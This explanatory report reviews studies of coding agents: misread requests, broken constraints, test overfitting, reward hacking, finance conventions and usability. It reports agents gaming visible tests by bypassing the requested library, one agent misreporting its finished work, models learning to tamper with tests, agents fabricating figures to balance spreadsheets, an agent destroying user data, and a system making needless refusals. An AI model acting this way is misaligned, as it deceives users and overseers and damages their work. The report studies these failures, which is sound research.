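In a typical misreading, a developer with a page of trending memes asked an agent, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed and built infinite scroll, which loads more memes as the user moves down the page. The developer then asked how to get to the next page, and the agent explained that this wasn't necessary. The developer had apparently pictured buttons or page numbers and saw no need to mention them. A test that requested the second portion of the list and checked its contents would pass for either design, because both fetch the list one portion at a time.

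Tang and colleagues traced 44.10% of the misreadings to underspecified requests like this one. That figure is less certain than the others, because two researchers who independently labelled the causes of 100 episodes agreed on only 65% of them, and the model's labels matched their final verdict on 72%.

Other misreadings had different causes. One developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slides' proportions, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape and had only asked for an explanation. Answering the question would have prevented the mistake, and more detail about the slides might have too.

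Broken constraints were more common than misreadings. In these episodes, the developer had already said what was wanted, for example that the agent should make only a small change to a database, and the agent did something else. Tang and colleagues attributed 73.68% of them to a plain failure to follow instructions, which better guessing about the developer's intent wouldn't fix.

The two categories can be hard to tell apart. In an episode that the model labelled as a broken constraint, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent replaced the existing store of user accounts, destroying its data, and its next attempt would have deleted the store again. The developer's complaint shows that keeping the accounts was essential, but the published extract contains no instruction to keep them. The requirement seems to have been unstated until the agent violated it. If there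 are other cases like this, the 38.33% includes some failures to infer intent.

Complaints per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The shares of complaints about faulty code and misdiagnosed projects also fell, while the shares about broken constraints and misreported work rose. The share about misread intent showed no clear trend within either code editors or command-line tools. Tang and colleagues suggest that model developers may have trained their models mainly on what is easy to measure, such as whether tests pass.

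*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from developers who use a tool that records their sessions and links them to the code they eventually save to the project. Researchers can therefore see what happened to the code as well as what people wrote about it. By September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. More than a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions came from an early release of this dataset, so the two sets of findings are not independent.

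In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the dataset, users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, or 50.2% counting the times they interrupted the agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Work on the visible parts of an application drew some of the most pushback, at 74%.

A rate of half of all prompts is far higher than Tang and colleagues found, mainly because Baumann and colleagues define pushback more broadly. Their definition includes reports of crashes, as well as users adding a detail they had left out or changing their minds halfway through. "Actually, let's do X instead" counts, even if the agent did exactly what it was told. The language model that applied the labels was also less reliable. It agreed with 79% of 100 human verdicts on whether a message was pushback at all.

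Most sessions still ended reasonably well. A language model rated the success of each one from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored at least 50. Users often got what they wanted after correcting the agent, which a benchmark that allows only one attempt can't measure. Neither dataset systematically records whether the code was passing its tests when the user objected, so the logs can be used to measure how often users and agents disagree about what to build, but not how often they disagree about code that passes its tests.

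### Dissatisfaction that leaves no trace

A complaint appears in the logs only if the user notices the problem and mentions it to the agent. Someone who spots a wrong label on a button may find it quicker to correct the text than to explain the problem. Tang and colleagues deliberately excluded such silent repairs because chat logs don't reliably show them. They point out that this distorts the share of each type of problem as well as the total. People tend to complain when an agent ignores an instruction but often fix small coding errors themselves, so broken constraints probably make up a smaller share of all problems than the logs suggest.

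Some users give up and throw away the code. Baumann and colleagues' dataset leaves out these sessions because their recording tool publishes a session only when the developer saves code from it. The recorded sessions had an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Nobody knows what proportion of all sessions developers abandoned, but Baumann and colleagues calculated that if it was 10%, and each abandoned session deserved a zero, the true average would be 65.9. If it was 30%, the average would be 51.2.

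Comparing the agent's output with the saved code shows some of the silent rejections. Only 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in the project, up from 44.3% in the April release. People had deleted most of the lost lines. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand, and in 92 of them the code didn't come back in any form. But a deletion alone doesn't show why the developer made it. They may have disliked the code, or they may have asked for an experiment and learned what they needed from it.

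Keeping the code doesn't prove that users were satisfied with it either. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, users kept 65.0% of its lines, compared with 55.9% where people and agents wrote the code together. Agents may do better work when left alone, or users may look less closely. The security results suggest that the difference is at least partly due to users looking less closely. Baumann and colleagues used an automated tool to scan the code for known weaknesses before and after each saved change. Changes written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for changes written entirely by people. Such tools raise false alarms, and a single rule about automated build scripts accounted for a third of the findings. But all of this code had passed whatever checks the users chose to make, and probably few users knew about the weaknesses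 and wanted to keep them.

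## What happens when an agent can see the tests?

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench hide the tests that decide the score from the agent. In everyday work, an agent can usually run the tests as often as it likes, and each failure points to something to fix. This helps the agent find mistakes, but also gives it a target narrower than the request.

### A table rebuilt with and without tests

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes an experiment at Microsoft in which both effects appear. The agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of parts for web pages. People can sort and select the table's rows, resize its columns and navigate by keyboard. The original uses React, a framework for building web pages. The agents had to rebuild it for another framework, Angular, as a library, which is a set of parts that programmers can use in their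 own applications. The instructions asked them to deliver it as reusable building blocks, "not as monolithic demos". The agents also had the original's code, which left little doubt about how the table should behave.

The researchers had 222 tests, each checking one behaviour in a web browser, such as whether the sort arrow moves to the column a user clicks. A library doesn't display anything by itself, so the tests need a demo, a small application that puts the table on a page. The original table passes all 222 tests.

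The agents were GitHub's Copilot command-line tool with Claude Opus 4.7 and the same tool with GPT-5.5. Each did the task three times under each of three conditions, making 18 runs:

- **No tests.** The instructions told the agent to check its work against the original and stop when it believed the library was complete.
- **Tests with a warning.** The agent could run the tests, but the instructions said to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal".
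- **Tests without the warning.** The instructions told the agent to fix any failures, and to stop when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

After each test run, the agent saw the name of every test and whether it had passed. It couldn't read the tests' code, so it learned which behaviours were wrong but not how the tests checked them.

### Did the demo use the library?

A proper demo takes its table from the library, so testing the demo also tests the library. But an agent can write the sorting code directly into the demo, and the tests will still pass. Ma and colleagues therefore inspected the code for four features: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. For each one, they checked whether the library contained working code and whether the demo called it.

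The researchers confirmed the findings by replacing a library function with one that does nothing, then rerunning the tests for that feature. In one Claude run, disabling the library's column resizing reduced the passes from 29 out of 29 to 17, so the demo had been relying on it. In a GPT-5.5 run that also passed all 29, disabling it changed nothing, because the demo had its own resizing code. The inspection found 12 cases of unused library code like this, and disabling the code did not change the test results in any of them.

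| Agent | Tests available | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Features for which the demo bypassed the library (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 177, 165, 189 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 148, 166, 173 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, – |
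| GPT-5.5 | Yes, without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

A dash means that the researchers had to write the demo themselves.

The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. All 11 runs in which the agent did run them scored 221 or 222, but in 7 of those the demo bypassed the library for at least one feature. Besides the 12 cases of unused code, there were 8 in which the library had no working code for the feature. One GPT-5.5 run put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library. In its closing message, the agent still described "standalone table primitives" and reported that the tests had passed.

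Anyone trying the demo would be satisfied, but a programmer who imported the library to get a sortable table might find that it couldn't sort, or that none of the 222 tests had ever run its sorting code. The user had explicitly asked for a reusable library, but the agents neglected that requirement, which the tests didn't check. In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", the harness being the program that runs the tests.

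Claude bypassed the library in two of its six runs with tests, and neither of those two runs included the warning. GPT-5.5 did so in all five runs in which it used the tests, with or without the warning. With so few runs, the difference between the agents could easily be due to chance. Claude also skipped other work when it had the tests. In all six of those runs, it wrote neither its own unit tests nor the file needed to publish the library, even when the library worked, though it always wrote both when it didn't have the tests.

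In the one GPT-5.5 run where the agent never used the tests, it worked for about nine minutes. It opened the help text for the test command, built a library without a demo, and stopped. The run's score falls within the range of the runs without tests. Ma and colleagues conclude that the trouble starts when an agent uses the tests, not merely when it has access to them. One run is weak evidence for that, especially since the agent built no demo where it could have put the code instead of in the library.

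### Other explanations, and the benefit

The need for a demo may explain part of the result. Agents with tests had to build one, and they also received the original's demo pages to work from. Agents without tests produced no demo that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each run and connected it to the library. These agents therefore had little opportunity to put code in the wrong place. Ma and colleagues reply that developers normally build a demo for this kind of library and should know to base it on the library. Their point is reasonable, but the same failure might not occur with a calculation library, for example, because its tests can call its functions directly.

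The researchers' demos also affected the scores of runs without tests. Correcting a mistake in one demo lowered a score from 170 to 148. The researchers estimate that the remaining errors affect at most 8 tests per run, too few to explain why these runs fell 33 to 74 tests short of a perfect score.

The experiment covers one task, so it shows that two commercial agents can behave this way but not how often they do. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests check them in combination. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but fewer of the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, meaning that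 the agent pursued the score instead of the goal. But combining features is also harder than building them separately, and the main experiments include no agents working without visible tests, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from seeing the tests.

Seeing the tests also helped the agents. Without them, Ma and colleagues' agents declared the work finished with 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours missing or wrong. The agents' own unit tests didn't click and drag in the table as a user would. In one run, Claude considered a browser test but decided that its unit tests were enough. With the 222 tests, the agents fixed nearly all of these faults. The three Claude runs with the warning gave the best results in the study, with every test passing and the library handling all four features. Some of the improvement may come from extra effort, because Claude worked for 17 to 27 minutes without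 the tests and 65 to 221 minutes with them.

### Tests that agents write themselves

A new feature often has no tests yet, so the agent writes some. A useful test normally needs an assertion, a line that compares a result with the expected one. Without one, the test usually fails only if the code crashes.

*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 test-file changes from 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. It counted an assertion as strong if it compared values or checked for a particular error, type or piece of content, and as weak if it checked only that some result existed. Of the changes, 80.2% had weak assertions or none.

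The first figure overstates the problem, because Banik and colleagues looked only at added lines, and someone who edits an existing test file may leave good assertions in place. Among newly created files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The study doesn't compare agents with human programmers, and its data end in July 2025, so current agents may do better. A strong assertion also isn't necessarily a good one. The test that splits 90 among three people has a strong assertion but misses the lost cent.

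Agents sometimes leave out assertions and print results to inspect themselves. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) studied the test files that agents create while working on SWE-bench Verified. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote such files, they contained about 20 lines that print values and 5 assertions per task. Printing a value helps the agent understand the code, but it won't alert anyone if the code breaks later.

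Chen and colleagues also told two models to write new tests and two others not to. The number of tasks each model solved changed by at most 13 out of 500. When told to write tests, GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks it had previously failed, but failed 27 it had previously solved.

### Why an agent's tests repeat its mistakes

If an agent takes "split the bill evenly" to mean rounding each share, its own test for a bill of 100.00 split three ways will check for three shares of 33.33. The test will pass even though the shares total one cent less than the bill.

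An agent can repeat an error because it misreads the request the same way twice, or because it copies the error from its code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect of seeing the code. They collected faulty programs written by five language models. The models then wrote tests, either from the task description alone or in a conversation that already contained the faulty program. A fault counted as caught only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

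Tests written from the description alone caught about 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the code. In a related experiment, models that could see the code caught only about two percentage points more faults when they also had the description, so they seem to have relied mainly on the code. Asking them to reason step by step didn't solve the problem.

Writing the tests first, or in a fresh conversation, therefore helps, but the tests still missed about three-quarters of the faults. The researchers deliberately chose hard-to-detect faults in short programming exercises, so these rates may not apply to everyday work. A fresh conversation also can't supply a requirement that the request leaves out. In Haing and colleagues' experiment, a model's five solutions usually contained the same wrong guess, and tests based on the same request could easily contain it too. Having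 the user approve the expected results gives the agent information it didn't have.

Revising code to satisfy faulty tests can make the code worse. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, revise code and tests when the code failed the tests. The revised code passed the model's own test in 22 tasks but failed the benchmark's hidden tests in 14 of them.

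### Does training on test results strengthen these habits?

Developers commonly train coding models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Often, the model only has to pass the tests to earn the reward. Ma and colleagues leave open whether such training caused the behaviour they saw.

The most direct evidence on unwanted changes comes from Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*. They trained three Qwen models to repair faulty programs, using test results as the only reward. They also asked the models to fix programs that were already correct. The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

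| Before → after training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs that passed the tests | 36.5% → 55.1% | 41.2% → 63.9% | 72.9% → 76.3% |
| Edited lines that the repair needed | 35.8% → 30.0% | 43.9% → 41.7% | 49.8% → 43.2% |
| Correct programs left unchanged | 30.6% → 19.3% | 36.6% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 26.9% |
| Correct programs broken | 19.3% → 17.8% | 18.7% → 11.4% | 15.5% → 12.6% |

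Training made the models better at repairs but more likely to change code that didn't need changing. But they broke correct programs less often, so many of the extra changes were unnecessary rather than harmful. Asking a model to fix a correct program also encourages it to change something. When Zhan and colleagues added a reward for precise edits, the models left 46% to 52% of the correct programs alone, with pass rates about as high as before. This suggests that the models made unnecessary changes because the original reward didn't account for precision, and that a better reward can reduce them.

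Deliberately exploiting tests is a different habit, and the evidence on it is mixed. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight small models arithmetic puzzles that they could solve honestly or pass by tampering with the puzzle or its test. Only two learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the other models on worked examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, two of those models cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak. Reinforcement learning may therefore amplify a habit a model has already picked up from examples.

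Such a change may not show up in test scores. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes a training run in which the pass rate stayed high while the share of tasks solved without shortcuts fell. Penalising shortcuts during training raised that share from 40% to 61% on average across three benchmarks. But cheating doesn't always work. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual check of 700 solutions from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Sixty showed signs of cheating, mostly answers copied from the sample tests, and 59 of the 60 failed all the hidden tests.

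## Which finance conventions do tests miss, and do agents follow them?

A domain convention is a rule that practitioners in a field follow by default and seldom write down. Finance has many, and they affect how much people pay. Code that follows the wrong one usually runs without an error and returns a plausible amount. As with the restaurant bill, a test misses the mistake if its inputs give the same result under the right and wrong conventions.

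### One loan, three amounts of interest

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function that calculates simple interest on a loan. The formula is:

interest = principal × annual rate × fraction of a year

The request doesn't say how to work out the fraction. Bankers call a rule for doing so a day count convention, and there are several. For a loan of 1,000,000 at 6% from 31 January to 31 July 2026, three common ones give three different amounts:

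| Convention | How it measures the period | Fraction of a year | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual/365 | Calendar days, divided by 365 | 181/365 | 29,753.42 |
| Actual/360 | Calendar days, divided by 360 | 181/360 | 30,166.67 |
| 30/360 | Days if every month had 30, divided by 360 | 180/360 | 30,000.00 |

All three are legitimate, and the highest exceeds the lowest by 413.25.

Now suppose the only test covers the full year from 1 January 2025 and expects 60,000. Actual/360 fails because it gives 365/360 of 60,000, or 60,833.33. Actual/365 gives 365/365 of 60,000 and 30/360 gives 360/360, so both pass. A full year is one of the few periods for which these two conventions agree, and it is a natural choice for a test because the test's author can work out the answer mentally.

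The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade association, publishes standard definitions that contracts can cite. Eclipse Software's *Day Count Conventions* matches the common conventions to sections of ISDA's 2006 definitions. A securities filing on the website CapEdge spells out the calculation for the 30/360 family, in which Y, M and D are the year, month and day at the start (1) and end (2) of the period:

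days = 360 × (Y2 − Y1) + 30 × (M2 − M1) + (D2 − D1)

Under 30/360, a start date on the 31st counts as the 30th. An end date on the 31st counts as the 30th only if the start date falls on the 30th or 31st. For the loan above, both dates become the 30th, so the result is 180 days.

The similar 30E/360 convention always moves an end date on the 31st to the 30th. For a loan from 15 January to 31 July, 30/360 gives 196 days and interest of 32,666.67, while 30E/360 gives 195 days and interest of 32,500.00. The January-to-July loan in the table doesn't show this difference, because both conventions give 180 days for it.

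### When the name isn't enough

Even a request that names a convention can be ambiguous. ISDA's *Euro market ACT/ACT Day Count Conventions* (2011) introduces a memo on three versions of Actual/Actual for contracts in euros. *Actual/365 (Fixed) day count convention*, a page in the documentation of the financial software library QuantLib.js, warns that "Actual/365" without the word "Fixed" can mean one of those versions, which divides days in a leap year by 366. The two readings give the same result throughout 2026. From 31 January to 31 July 2028, a leap year, the same loan would cost 29,917.81 under Actual/365 (Fixed) and 29,836.07 under the Actual/Actual version.

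The names of conventions can also change meaning. FpML's *Additional day count fraction schemes needed to support 2006 ISDA Definitions* (2007), an issue-tracker entry for a derivatives data standard, records that ISDA redefined "30E/360" in 2006 and gave the old rule a new name. The old rule treats the last day of February as the 30th. From 28 February to 31 July 2026, the old rule normally counts 150 days and the new rule counts 152, a difference of 333.33 on this loan. To apply the right rule, a programmer has to know which edition of the ISDA definitions the contract cites.

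The contract normally sets the day count convention, and market custom guides the people who write it. According to *Day count fraction* (2022), part of an International Capital Market Association (ICMA) handbook, fixed-rate bonds in currencies other than the US dollar customarily use ICMA's own version of Actual/Actual. A single contract can also use two conventions. One in Law Insider's collection applies 30/360 while the interest rate is fixed and actual days over 360 once it floats. A program that wrongly used 30/360 throughout would still pass every test of the fixed period.

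### Rounding, tax, currencies and percentages

A 5% fee on 2.50 is 0.125, which a program has to round to whole cents. Rounding halves up gives 0.13. Half-even rounding, which moves an exact half to the nearest even digit, gives 0.12 and avoids an upward drift over many transactions. On 2.70, the fee is 0.135 and both methods give 0.14, so a test with that amount passes either way. An agent may choose a method without noticing, because Python's built-in rounding function uses half-even while Excel's rounds positive halves up. The law occasionally sets the method, as when countries adopted the euro and EU rules required exact halves to round up in conversions. Otherwise, the choice usually depends on the company's own practice.

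Sales tax can be rounded on each line or once for the whole invoice, and the two methods can give different totals. Take three items at 0.99 each, taxed at 20%. The tax on one item is 0.198, which rounds to 0.20, so rounding each line gives 0.60. The tax on the 2.97 total is 0.594, so rounding once gives 0.59. A test with a single item can't expose the difference. Tax law determines which method applies, but it sometimes lets businesses choose, as Australia's does for its goods and services tax.

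The number of decimal places depends on the currency. The Japanese yen has none in everyday use, and the Kuwaiti dinar has three. Many payment services expect amounts in a currency's smallest unit, so programmers often multiply by 100. That charges a customer 50,000 yen for a 500-yen purchase and half a dinar for a 5-dinar purchase, because a dinar has 1,000 fils. Tests that use only dollars and euros would still pass. The international standard ISO 4217 lists the number of decimal places for each currency.

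Programs also differ in whether they store 6% as 6 or as 0.06. Mistaking 6 for a fraction produces interest of 600%, which most people would notice. A rate of 0.5 is more dangerous because it could mean half a percent or 50%. A year's interest on 1,000,000 would then be either 5,000 or 500,000. The correct reading depends on how the rest of the project stores its rates.

### Who decides, and where an agent can look

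| Convention | What usually settles it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Day count | The contract | The terms of the loan or bond |
| Rounding of exact halves | Law in some cases, otherwise house practice | Regulations, then the company's existing code |
| Tax per line or per invoice | Tax law, or house practice where the law allows both | The tax authority's guidance, then past invoices |
| Decimals in a currency | An international standard | ISO 4217 and the payment service's documentation |
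| 6 or 0.06 | House practice | Stored data and the code that uses the function |
| "JPY 500" or "¥500" on a screen | Taste | Existing screens |

An agent can look up a law or a standard if it knows which country or currency is involved. It can read a contract only if someone has put it where the agent can find it. It may be able to see house practice in the project, but can't work it out from general knowledge. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from construction, where each company has its own tables for matching jobs, suppliers and cost codes across accounting systems. Srivastava, whose company works on such agents, argues that a trustworthy agent reads the table instead of inferring it, and that a good test should penalize guessing. If neither the project nor a published source contains the answer, the agent has to ask the user or risk a wrong guess.

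### Noticing that a convention is open

An agent can look up a convention or ask about it only if it notices that there is a choice. *VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) presents a system that withholds a number when a question doesn't justify one. The system answers single finance questions rather than building software features, but a coding agent that writes an interest function faces the same decision.

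The system has a library of 250 cards, each for one kind of calculation. A card contains the formula's code, the inputs it needs, limits on their values, and a list of known ambiguities. A hard ambiguity, such as whether a loan rate is a percentage or a decimal, changes the computation. A soft ambiguity, such as whether a correct total is in dollars or thousands of dollars, changes only how to read the result.

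Each question goes through the same steps:

1. A language model chooses a card. The system stops if no card fits, or if the question is too vague to choose between several.
2. The model matches the values in the question to the card's inputs, and the system asks for any that are missing.
3. Ordinary code checks the values against the card's limits. The loan card rejects any rate of 1.0 or more, so it catches a 6 that should have been 0.06.
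4. The model checks whether the question leaves any of the listed ambiguities open. If a hard one is open, the system stops and presents the options. If a soft one is open, it continues with a warning.
5. The card's code calculates the answer.

Ko and colleagues tested the system on 80 questions, altered from clear ones so that they no longer justified a single unqualified number. They compared the system with another that used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and received the same candidate formulas. The comparison system wrote its own program, and its prompt described the same kinds of checks. The table gives the share of questions that each system answered with an unjustified number.

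| What was wrong with the question | Checks described in the prompt | VerifiQuant |
|---|---|---|
| It left a convention open | 80% | 21.7% |
| It contained a value outside the limits | 30% | 8.3% |
| It lacked an input | 0% | 10% |
| It was out of scope | 0% | 1.7% |
| All 80 questions | 27.5% | 10.4% |

The comparison system detected every missing input but overlooked most of the open conventions. A program can't easily finish a calculation without a number it needs, but it can always assume a convention, such as reading 0.5 as 50%. VerifiQuant's 10% for missing inputs comes from two questions that the researchers had mislabelled. In both, the missing number had a standard default, so an answer was justified.

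The model did better when it considered one thing at a time and had a specific list of things to look for. Asking it to decide step by step, instead of all at once, reduced unjustified answers from 27.5% to 15.8%. Giving it the relevant part of the card at each step reduced them to 8.8%, about the same as VerifiQuant, even though the model was judging the limits itself.

VerifiQuant's caution led it to refuse some clear questions. It answered 84.0% of 250 such questions, compared with 92.9% for the system with checks in its prompt and 99.2% for a system without checks. It answered 81.2% of all 250 correctly, compared with 92.0% and 96.8% for the other two. This many needless refusals may be acceptable for a bank's regulatory reports but not for a quick estimate.

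The test also favoured VerifiQuant, because the researchers made the flawed questions from its own cards. Every convention they left open was therefore listed on a card, and nothing in the design detects a convention that nobody thought to list. To address this, Ko and colleagues had five people with finance training label 80 other questions. Of the 46 that called for something other than a number, VerifiQuant answered 4 and the comparison system 6, a difference that could easily be chance. VerifiQuant declined the rest mostly because it found no suitable card, which is also why it answered only 7 of the 34 questions that deserved an answer.

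All the experiments used Gemini 2.5 models, which are now old. With the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the comparison system's rate on the 80 flawed questions fell to 22.1% and VerifiQuant's stayed at 10.4%. Most of the remaining difference came from open conventions.

### Trading programs that misread prices

In June 2022, Amazon replaced each of its shares with 20 cheaper ones. This stock split cut the quoted price by 95% without making shareholders any poorer. *FIN-RSI* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that read the quoted prices without adjusting for the split. The program followed a momentum strategy, which bets that recent price movements will continue, so it treated the split as a crash and bet against Amazon for 25 trading days. It reported no error and still produced a backtest, a simulation of how the strategy would have performed in the past.

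Another common mistake is to use a day's closing price to decide what to buy, then assume that the program bought at that same price. By the time anyone knows the closing price, it is too late to buy at it, so the backtest can show profits that nobody could have earned.

Ye and colleagues wrote six checks for such programs. None of them needs to know the correct output, which partly avoids the oracle problem:

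- The output contains only finite numbers.
- Restating the same prices with the split already accounted for leaves the output unchanged.
- Changing the prices from a certain day onwards doesn't affect the positions up to and including that day.
- The program takes some positions.
- It sizes them as the task specifies.
- It holds nothing during the warm-up, before it has enough past prices to apply its rule.

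Passing all six doesn't prove that a program is right, so the researchers counted a program as valid only if it also matched an independent solution hidden from the models.

The study tested 20 openly available models on six trading tasks and allowed up to three programs per attempt. In some conditions, the models could use a library of finance functions that already handled splits and timing correctly.

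| Help with the library | Valid attempts |
|---|---|
| No library | 9.7% |
| A description of how to call it | 16.1% |
| The same description, with each trading rule in one line | 16.1% |
| A search step in which the model picks the matching function | 29.2% |
| The name of the right function | 29.7% |

Without the library, 258 of the 451 programs that ran traded on the price they had just read, compared with 33 of 263 with the search step. Access to correct code alone helped less, because most programs in that condition imported the library but still used the model's own version of the trading rule.

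Ye and colleagues tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial models. Size made a big difference. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the search step raised the share of valid attempts from 23.6% to 64.6%. The low overall figures are therefore weak evidence about the agents that most developers use. The tasks also included the data needed to adjust for splits, which gave the models a strong hint that adjustment was necessary.

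### Payments that work on screen

In *Alipay-PIBench*, Ying, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that add payments to existing applications. Their employer, Ant Group, runs the payment service Alipay. Half of the 18 tasks ask the agent to build a basic payment flow. The other half start with a working flow and ask the agent to make it safer, for instance by rejecting forged payment notices and preventing improper refunds.

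On the safety tasks, six models met an average of 97.03% of the requirements that end-to-end tests checked. An LLM judge reviewed the code for other requirements, such as keeping payment records consistent with the shop's own orders, and found that the code met 61.05% of them. The two methods covered different requirements, and the judge could be mistaken, so the 36-point gap doesn't show how many working payment flows were unsafe. But a successful payment was weak evidence that the code handled money safely. The gap was reversed in the basic task for one product that holds a deposit on a customer's account, where the judge approved 96.4% of what it checked but the code met only 39.3% of the end-to-end requirements.

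Some decisions about payments belong to the business. Stripe's *Reading the signals*, by David Benchi, who reviews customers' code for the payment company, describes a shop that created each order only after the customer's bank had approved the payment. If the customer closed the browser tab in between, the shop had the money but no order. Another program kept retrying cards that the bank would never accept, which made the shop's approval rate appear to be 43% when it was above 90%. Neither program reported an error. In each review, Benchi spends fifteen minutes asking what should happen to the money and what must never happen to it before looking at any code. These are anecdotes from a company with a product to sell, and Benchi doesn't say how common such cases are.

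Agents can do well when the requirements are clear. *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?*, by Liang and Ho, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on four tasks involving both a server and a web page, in a benchmark of 11 Stripe projects. The agents' own tests were less reliable. After updating a program, some agents sent it a made-up customer number, received an error message and concluded that the program worked. An error is the right response to a customer who doesn't exist, but it doesn't show whether the program works for real customers.

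### Spreadsheets that stop calculating

Financial analysts forecast a company's results in spreadsheets, linking the cells with formulas so that a change to expected sales growth also changes the profits, taxes and debts. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often typed in fixed values where there should have been formulas. A test that compared the cells with the expected numbers would pass, and the user might not find the fault until an assumption changed.

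Analysts detect mistakes in a balance sheet by checking that a company's assets equal its debts plus the owners' share. When the two sides didn't match, the agents often made up a figure to close the gap, so the check passed even though the mistake was still there. One agent also used about 88 hidden rows, with some labels in white text, to imitate a table that Excel can produce with a built-in feature.

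Experts graded ten of these tasks, without relying on a comparison of final numbers:

| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Spreadsheets quicker to rebuild than to fix | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average time | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |

GPT-5.4 beat the human expert on three of the ten tasks. The experts' work also had faults, such as assuming a constant growth rate without giving a reason, but their formulas generally worked. Ten tasks are too few for precise comparisons, and stronger models have appeared since.

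Writing the conventions down made automatic grading more reliable. The correlation between an LLM judge's scores and the experts' was 0.20 when the judge had only a general scoring guide, and 0.62 when it had a detailed list of what a professional would look for. Even with the list, the judge scored the agents' work too generously.

### Does it help to supply the missing knowledge?

In other specialised fields, agents struggle even when they have the documentation. *KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested programming tasks that depended on recent software for building AI systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 6.1% of them on its own and 34.2% in the agent Claude Code, where it could search the documentation and source code and run what it wrote. A much smaller model's most common error was calling functions that don't exist, followed by breaking rules about the format or range of data.

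Jiang and colleagues chose recent software so that the models would have to learn it from the documentation. Day count conventions are decades old, and many websites explain them. A leading model can probably define 30E/360 correctly, so its main difficulty in finance is more likely to be noticing that the choice matters and finding out which convention applies.

Written guidance can help with both. Ying and colleagues gave agents a guide to Alipay's products, procedures and common pitfalls. Scores rose by 10.31 percentage points on average and improved in 101 of 108 comparisons. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8, gained 6.81 points. Ant Group wrote both the guide and the tests, so the guide may have suited these tasks unusually well. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, naming the right function made a difference, but adding one-line statements of the trading rules did not. Rules may be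 more useful to an agent when they come with working code or a procedure.

Guidance also has to be current. According to Stripe's *Developer keynote*, agents keep recommending a needlessly complicated way to accept payments, probably because their training data included old documentation and forum posts. A general guide also covers only what applies to everyone using a payment service or market. It can explain how 30/360 and Actual/365 differ, but the agent still needs the borrower's contract to know which one to use.

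## How can anyone tell whether a feature is usable?

A payment feature can calculate every amount correctly and still be hard to use. ISO's international standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines usability as the extent to which particular users can achieve particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular context of use. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely people reach their goals. Efficiency compares the results with the time, effort and money used to get them. Satisfaction is how well the experience meets people's needs and expectations. The context of use includes the users' tasks, equipment and surroundings.

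According to a note in the standard, usability is an outcome of somebody using a product, not an attribute of the product itself. Good design still makes a good outcome more likely.

### A transfer form that passes every test

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a form that sends money abroad. The form has six fields, including the recipient's name, the account number and the amount. It passes all its end-to-end tests: a valid transfer arrives, the bank deducts the right fee, and an invalid account number produces an error message and no transfer.

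A customer mistypes one digit of the account number. The correct error message appears, but the form clears all six fields. The customer fills them in again, sends 200.00, and later finds that 204.00 has left the account. The form never showed the 4.00 fee before confirmation, so someone who meant to spend 200.00 in total has spent more than intended.

The software hasn't malfunctioned. ISO would call the unexpected charge a use error, an action or omission that leads to a result the user didn't expect or the manufacturer didn't intend. ISO prefers this term to "user error" because it doesn't imply that the user is to blame.

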